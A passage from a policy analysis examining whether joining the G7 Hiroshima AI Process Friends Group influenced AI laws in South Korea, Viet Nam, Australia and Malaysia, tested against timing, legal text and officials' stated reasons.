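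The ministers met online on 20 October 2026, with France as chair. According to 春夏冬, they discussed cyberattacks, AI systems that escape human control, AI help with chemical, biological and radiological weapons, and what developers should do about these risks before and after releasing a model. In its statement as chair, France called for a coordinated G7 approach to sharing information about risks and incidents, and raised the option of a dedicated high-level group.

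Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea also attended the meeting. All except Brazil belong to the Friends Group. France invited the five countries only for the other item on the agenda, the protection of young people online.

There were reasons to keep the security discussion small, since governments are more willing to share sensitive information with close allies and several G7 countries are home to leading AI developers. The chair's statement built on the Hiroshima AI Process and listed the Reporting Framework among the existing work that governments could use, but the Friends Group had no part in the discussion. Japan's communications minister, Hisayuki Fujii, mentioned the group as a way to spread the G7's values around the world, which it would do after the G7 had decided on its message.

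## Whether membership changed national AI laws

A change in national law would be the best evidence against Boling's forecast that the process would produce little beyond high-level principles. Membership influenced a country's law if the government made a regulatory choice it would not have made outside the Friends Group. A law's similarity to the Code of Conduct does not establish this on its own. The Code recommends watermarks for AI-generated content and the EU's AI Act requires machine-readable marking, so a country that requires marking could have taken the idea from either document or from another source.

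Nobody can observe what a government would have done otherwise, but there are three useful tests:

- **Timing:** was the government already working towards this choice before it joined?
- **Text:** does the law or its official explanation cite the Hiroshima documents, or does it follow another model?
- **Stated reasons:** do ministers or drafters credit the process?

Japan's policy clearly passes the text test. Its AI law calls for guidelines in line with international norms, and Japan's Cabinet Office planned to refer to the Hiroshima documents and the OECD's AI principles when writing them. Because Japan led the process, its case isn't evidence about other members, but it shows that officials can easily acknowledge the documents when they use them.

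The 24 EU members outside the G7 make up more than a third of the Friends Group, and their main AI rules come from the EU's AI Act, which applies directly in every member state. The European Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024). The Friends Group was formed seven weeks later. If the Hiroshima AI Process affected the Act, it did so through the EU's own part in the G7 talks.

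South Korea, Viet Nam, Australia and Malaysia were free to choose their own rules, and they chose differently.

### South Korea

South Korea joined at the launch in May 2024, but its AI law had already been in development for years. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act* traces the law to a 2021 bill and attributes some of the delay to uncertainty around the April 2024 elections. At a meeting on 16 April 2024, sixteen days before the launch, the science ministry urged the National Assembly to pass the pending bill. The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT Discusses AI Laws and Regulations* reports that experts were to review the EU's AI Act at the same meeting. The Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026.

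The Act has special rules for "high-impact" AI. *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation by Georgetown University's CSET, defines this as systems that could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in areas such as health care, energy, hiring, loans and student assessment. According to the law firm Shin & Kim, companies' main duties are to disclose when AI has generated an output, manage risks and submit the results, and take extra measures to make high-impact systems safe and reliable. The science minister can investigate suspected violations.

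The Act's statement of purpose and definitions do not mention Hiroshima. Shin & Kim's summary of the safety duty, to "identify, assess, and mitigate risks", is close to the first action in the Code of Conduct, but the wording is standard in risk management, so the similarity does not show where the drafters found it. The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s Evolving AI Regulations* compares the Act's risk-based approach to the EU's.

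The national AI ethics principles that the South Korean government issued under the Act on 21 August 2026 do not cite the Hiroshima process. They were a more likely place for a reference because they are voluntary, like the Hiroshima code, and refer to international human rights norms and cooperation with other countries. Their explanatory notes include warnings about AI that deceives people, escapes human control or copies itself. The G7's code also lists self-copying as a risk, but by 2026 an official could have picked up that concern from many sources.

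South Korean officials gave domestic reasons for the AI Basic Act. When it passed, the Ministry of Science and ICT highlighted new institutions, support for industry and a foundation for trust. Bae Kyunghoon, the science minister, later called the draft enforcement decree an "institutional cornerstone for Korea to become a global leader in AI", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Enforcement Decree of AI Basic Act Open for Public Comment*.

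Membership therefore did not cause South Korea to legislate. It could have affected the Act's details in the eight months between the group's launch and the vote, but there is no sign that it did. The government has since begun applying the Act. One of its agencies published guidance for businesses on the day the law took effect, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*.

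### Viet Nam

Membership is more likely to have influenced Viet Nam's AI law, because the country passed it on 10 December 2025, a year after joining the group. The government's news portal, VGP, has published a full translation, *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Under the law, providers classify their own systems as high, medium or low risk. They must notify the science ministry of any high- or medium-risk system before putting it into service. A high-risk system must also pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the law's requirements, such as those on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. Providers must add machine-readable marks to AI-generated audio, images and video. Anyone who develops, provides or deploys a system has duties when a serious incident occurs. The law bans some uses, including exploiting the vulnerabilities of children or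 elderly people to cause harm.

The law took effect on 1 March 2026. Systems already in operation have until March 2027 to comply, or until September 2027 in health care, education and finance. By July 2026 the government had designated its categories of high-risk systems, according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026).

None of the 35 articles in Vietnam's AI law mentions the Hiroshima AI Process. Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026* traces many of the law's concepts to the EU's AI Act. Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam Artificial Intelligence Law foundation and outlook* (2026) also notes the resemblance, along with many discrepancies.

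An October 2025 draft of Vietnam's AI law, VIBonline's *Dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), defined "systemic risk" almost exactly as the EU does: a risk that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and can spread widely through the value chain. The final law has no such definition, and it mentions general-purpose models only as something the state should help to build. The Code of Conduct is about the most powerful of these models, so a government that wanted to put the code into law would have had good reason to keep the definition.

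The Vietnamese drafters also seem to have borrowed from South Korea. Their law defines AI as the electronic execution of human intellectual capabilities, and lists learning, reasoning, perception, judgment and language understanding. The South Korean Act has nearly the same definition, with the same five capabilities in the same order. Nothing in the Vietnamese law matches the Code of Conduct as closely.

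Japan featured in the Vietnamese debate. *Xây dựng khung pháp lý về trí tuệ nhân tạo*, by Thái, Nguyễn and Nguyễn, compared the EU's detailed rules, Japan's policy-oriented AI law and Britain's principles-based model to find lessons for Viet Nam. But the paper studied Japan's domestic law, and the National Assembly passed a law much closer to the EU's.

Vietnam's official reasons for its AI law were mostly domestic. *Vietnam’s first AI Law to take effect from March 2026* (2025), in Vietnam Investment Review, quotes a statement that the country urgently needed the law to carry out resolutions of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body. *First-ever Law on Artificial Intelligence approved* (2025), from Vietnam's Ministry of Science and Technology, says the law is in line with "international practices", a broad phrase that could cover the Hiroshima code or many other frameworks.

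### Australia

Of the four countries, only Australia directly cited the Hiroshima AI Process. In September 2024, four months after the country joined the Friends Group, its industry department proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings. They covered testing, transparency and accountability, and the government could have introduced them by amending existing laws, passing framework legislation or writing a new AI act.

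The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources wrote that focusing on the most advanced systems would "build on commitments developers have made" through the Hiroshima code and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a separate set of company pledges. This shows that Australian officials saw the code as a foundation for binding rules, which is how the G7 had described it.

This is only weak evidence that membership mattered. The department credited developers' commitments, and it could have cited a public document without belonging to the Friends Group. It said Australia would move closer to the approaches of the EU, Canada and the United Kingdom. The government had concluded in January 2024, before the group existed, that voluntary commitments from companies were not enough to prevent harm.

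Australia then dropped the guardrails in its National AI Plan of December 2025 and relied on existing laws, with support from a new AI Safety Institute, according to IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap*. Academics at ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, linked this reversal to the plan's primary goal of attracting international investment in data centres.

The policy shifted again on 15 July 2026, when Prime Minister Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, in *AI in Australia's interests*, announced mandatory Australian Standards for AI. Much of the detail concerned data centres, which would have to pay for new power supplies and use water efficiently, but the ministers also promised to protect artists' work from unauthorised AI training. They justified the plan by appealing to national interests and values, and did not mention Hiroshima. They expected to legislate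 in early 2027. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) reports that Parliament has appointed a committee to review whether existing laws are adequate.

Australia belonged to the Friends Group throughout, so membership cannot explain why its AI policy changed twice. The Hiroshima code of conduct is also compatible with every policy, so it gives a government little reason to choose one over another.

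### Malaysia

Malaysia's government has come closest to crediting the group. In July 2025 Gobind Singh Deo, the digital minister, told parliament that membership of the Friends Group and a network on new technology let Malaysia be "directly involved in discussions, policy formulation, and the sharing of best practices", according to Twentytwo13's *Cooperation with other nations, international bodies allows Malaysia to be involved*. But he was describing Malaysia's role in global governance and did not connect the group to the AI bill his ministry was preparing.

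Joining the Friends Group could have influenced Malaysia's AI bill, but there was little time for it to do so. Malaysia joined in 2025, and by 24 November Gobind had said the draft was nearly complete, according to The Star's *Bill to regulate AI risks nearly complete, says Gobind* (2025).

Malaysia's National AI Office published a consultation paper on 10 July 2026. Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia public consultation on the AI Governance Bill* (2026) describes a proposed central authority that would oversee AI developers and deployers. Both groups would have to give "due regard" to five principles: human dignity, transparency, accountability, safety and data governance. They would also have to report incidents, possibly including near misses. High-risk systems would need risk assessments, documentation and human oversight.

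The bill would prohibit systems developed or deployed with intent to cause harm. The paper's label for this category, "unacceptable risk", is also the usual name for the uses the EU bans, although the EU's Act lists specific practices rather than using a general test of intent. Baker McKenzie's summary does not mention Hiroshima.

Gobind has given other reasons for the bill. In February 2026 he presented it as a response to deepfakes and other complex threats (Bernama, *Digital Ministry Drafting AI Governance Bill To Combat Deepfakes*, 2026). In June he stressed that people and organisations must answer for harm because an AI system has no legal personality (Bernama, *AI Governance Bill To Ensure Human, Organisational Accountability*, 2026).

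Malaysia's case is still open. The consultation closed on 31 July, and the government wanted to complete the bill before the end of 2026, according to CyberPeace's *Malaysia's First AI Law Is Coming*. The proposed authority would write guidance and take part in international technical cooperation, so it could draw on the Hiroshima code even if the bill does not.

### Principles before regulation

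The best argument that the process could still shape national rules comes from the World Economic Forum, one of the group's partners. Callegari and Alaamer, in *Diverging paths to AI governance*, write that it gives countries still developing AI institutions a flexible way to align with shared principles "before formal regulation". To get from there to influence on law, the argument needs four premises:

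1. Some members have not yet settled how to regulate AI.
2. These governments adopt the Hiroshima principles in guidelines, strategies or agreements.
3. The principles they adopt early then shape the laws they write.
4. Membership of the Friends Group makes this more likely than the published documents would on their own.

Viet Nam and Malaysia joined the Friends Group before they had a comprehensive AI law, and some other members have not yet written one.

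There is some evidence that governments outside the G7 are taking up the principles. A Japan–ASEAN cooperation plan from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications includes comparing the code with ASEAN's guide, and Japan's partnership with Central Asia also mentions the process. The OECD refers to the code in its guidance on how companies should check for and address AI risks. But Japan or the OECD, the process's two main promoters, helped produce each of these documents. One aim of the ASEAN plan is also to encourage more countries to join the Friends Group, so it cannot be evidence of what joining leads to.

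Callegari and Alaamer cite ASEAN's Responsible AI Roadmap as their example. They report that participants at a 2025 World Economic Forum event in Kuala Lumpur highlighted how the process supports the roadmap by helping to harmonise governance, enable trusted data flows and test innovations safely. They do not identify anything in the roadmap that came from the Hiroshima documents.

Viet Nam is the main problem for the third premise. It was the kind of country the argument describes, and it passed an AI law about a year after joining the group, but that law took many of its concepts from Europe. Malaysia may still turn out differently.

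The fourth premise is the hardest to support. Governments could read the code from October 2023 without joining anything, and Australia needed to do no more than that to cite it. Callegari and Alaamer say that the process helps different national legal regimes coexist and does not replace them, but they do not claim that membership changes laws. Their claim is easier to defend, and a country could benefit in this way without changing its law.

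### Influence without citations

These tests could miss real influence. Soft law may work mainly through officials who meet, learn the same terms and start to see the same problems. Years later, they may draft a law without remembering where an idea came from, and laws rarely cite the conversations that shaped them.

At the Friends Group's first meeting, in Tokyo, a Japanese state minister said that a common understanding of shared challenges could promote international rule-making, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

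The group could have helped spread the definition that Viet Nam shares with South Korea. Both countries were members by the time of that meeting, five weeks after South Korea promulgated its Act. But the Act was public, and legislators often study foreign laws without meeting the people who wrote them. If the group did help, it spread a South Korean definition rather than the G7's code.

The objection is a good reason not to treat a missing citation as proof that the group had no effect, but it isn't evidence of an effect. Showing this kind of influence would require other evidence, such as successive drafts that moved towards the code after a meeting, or wording found in the Hiroshima documents but not in the OECD's principles or the EU's Act. Interviews with Vietnamese and Malaysian drafters about which texts they consulted would also help, especially if the interviewer had no ties to Japan's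 government.

The effect of membership may be easier to see in guidelines than in statutes, because officials can write guidelines without a parliamentary vote and the code is a set of practical recommendations. Southeast Asia would be a good place to compare guidelines, because Laos and Thailand joined earlier than Malaysia and Indonesia. If membership matters, Laos and Thailand should have moved their guidelines towards the code sooner, after allowing for differences in the four countries' AI industries and in how much other help they received from Japan.
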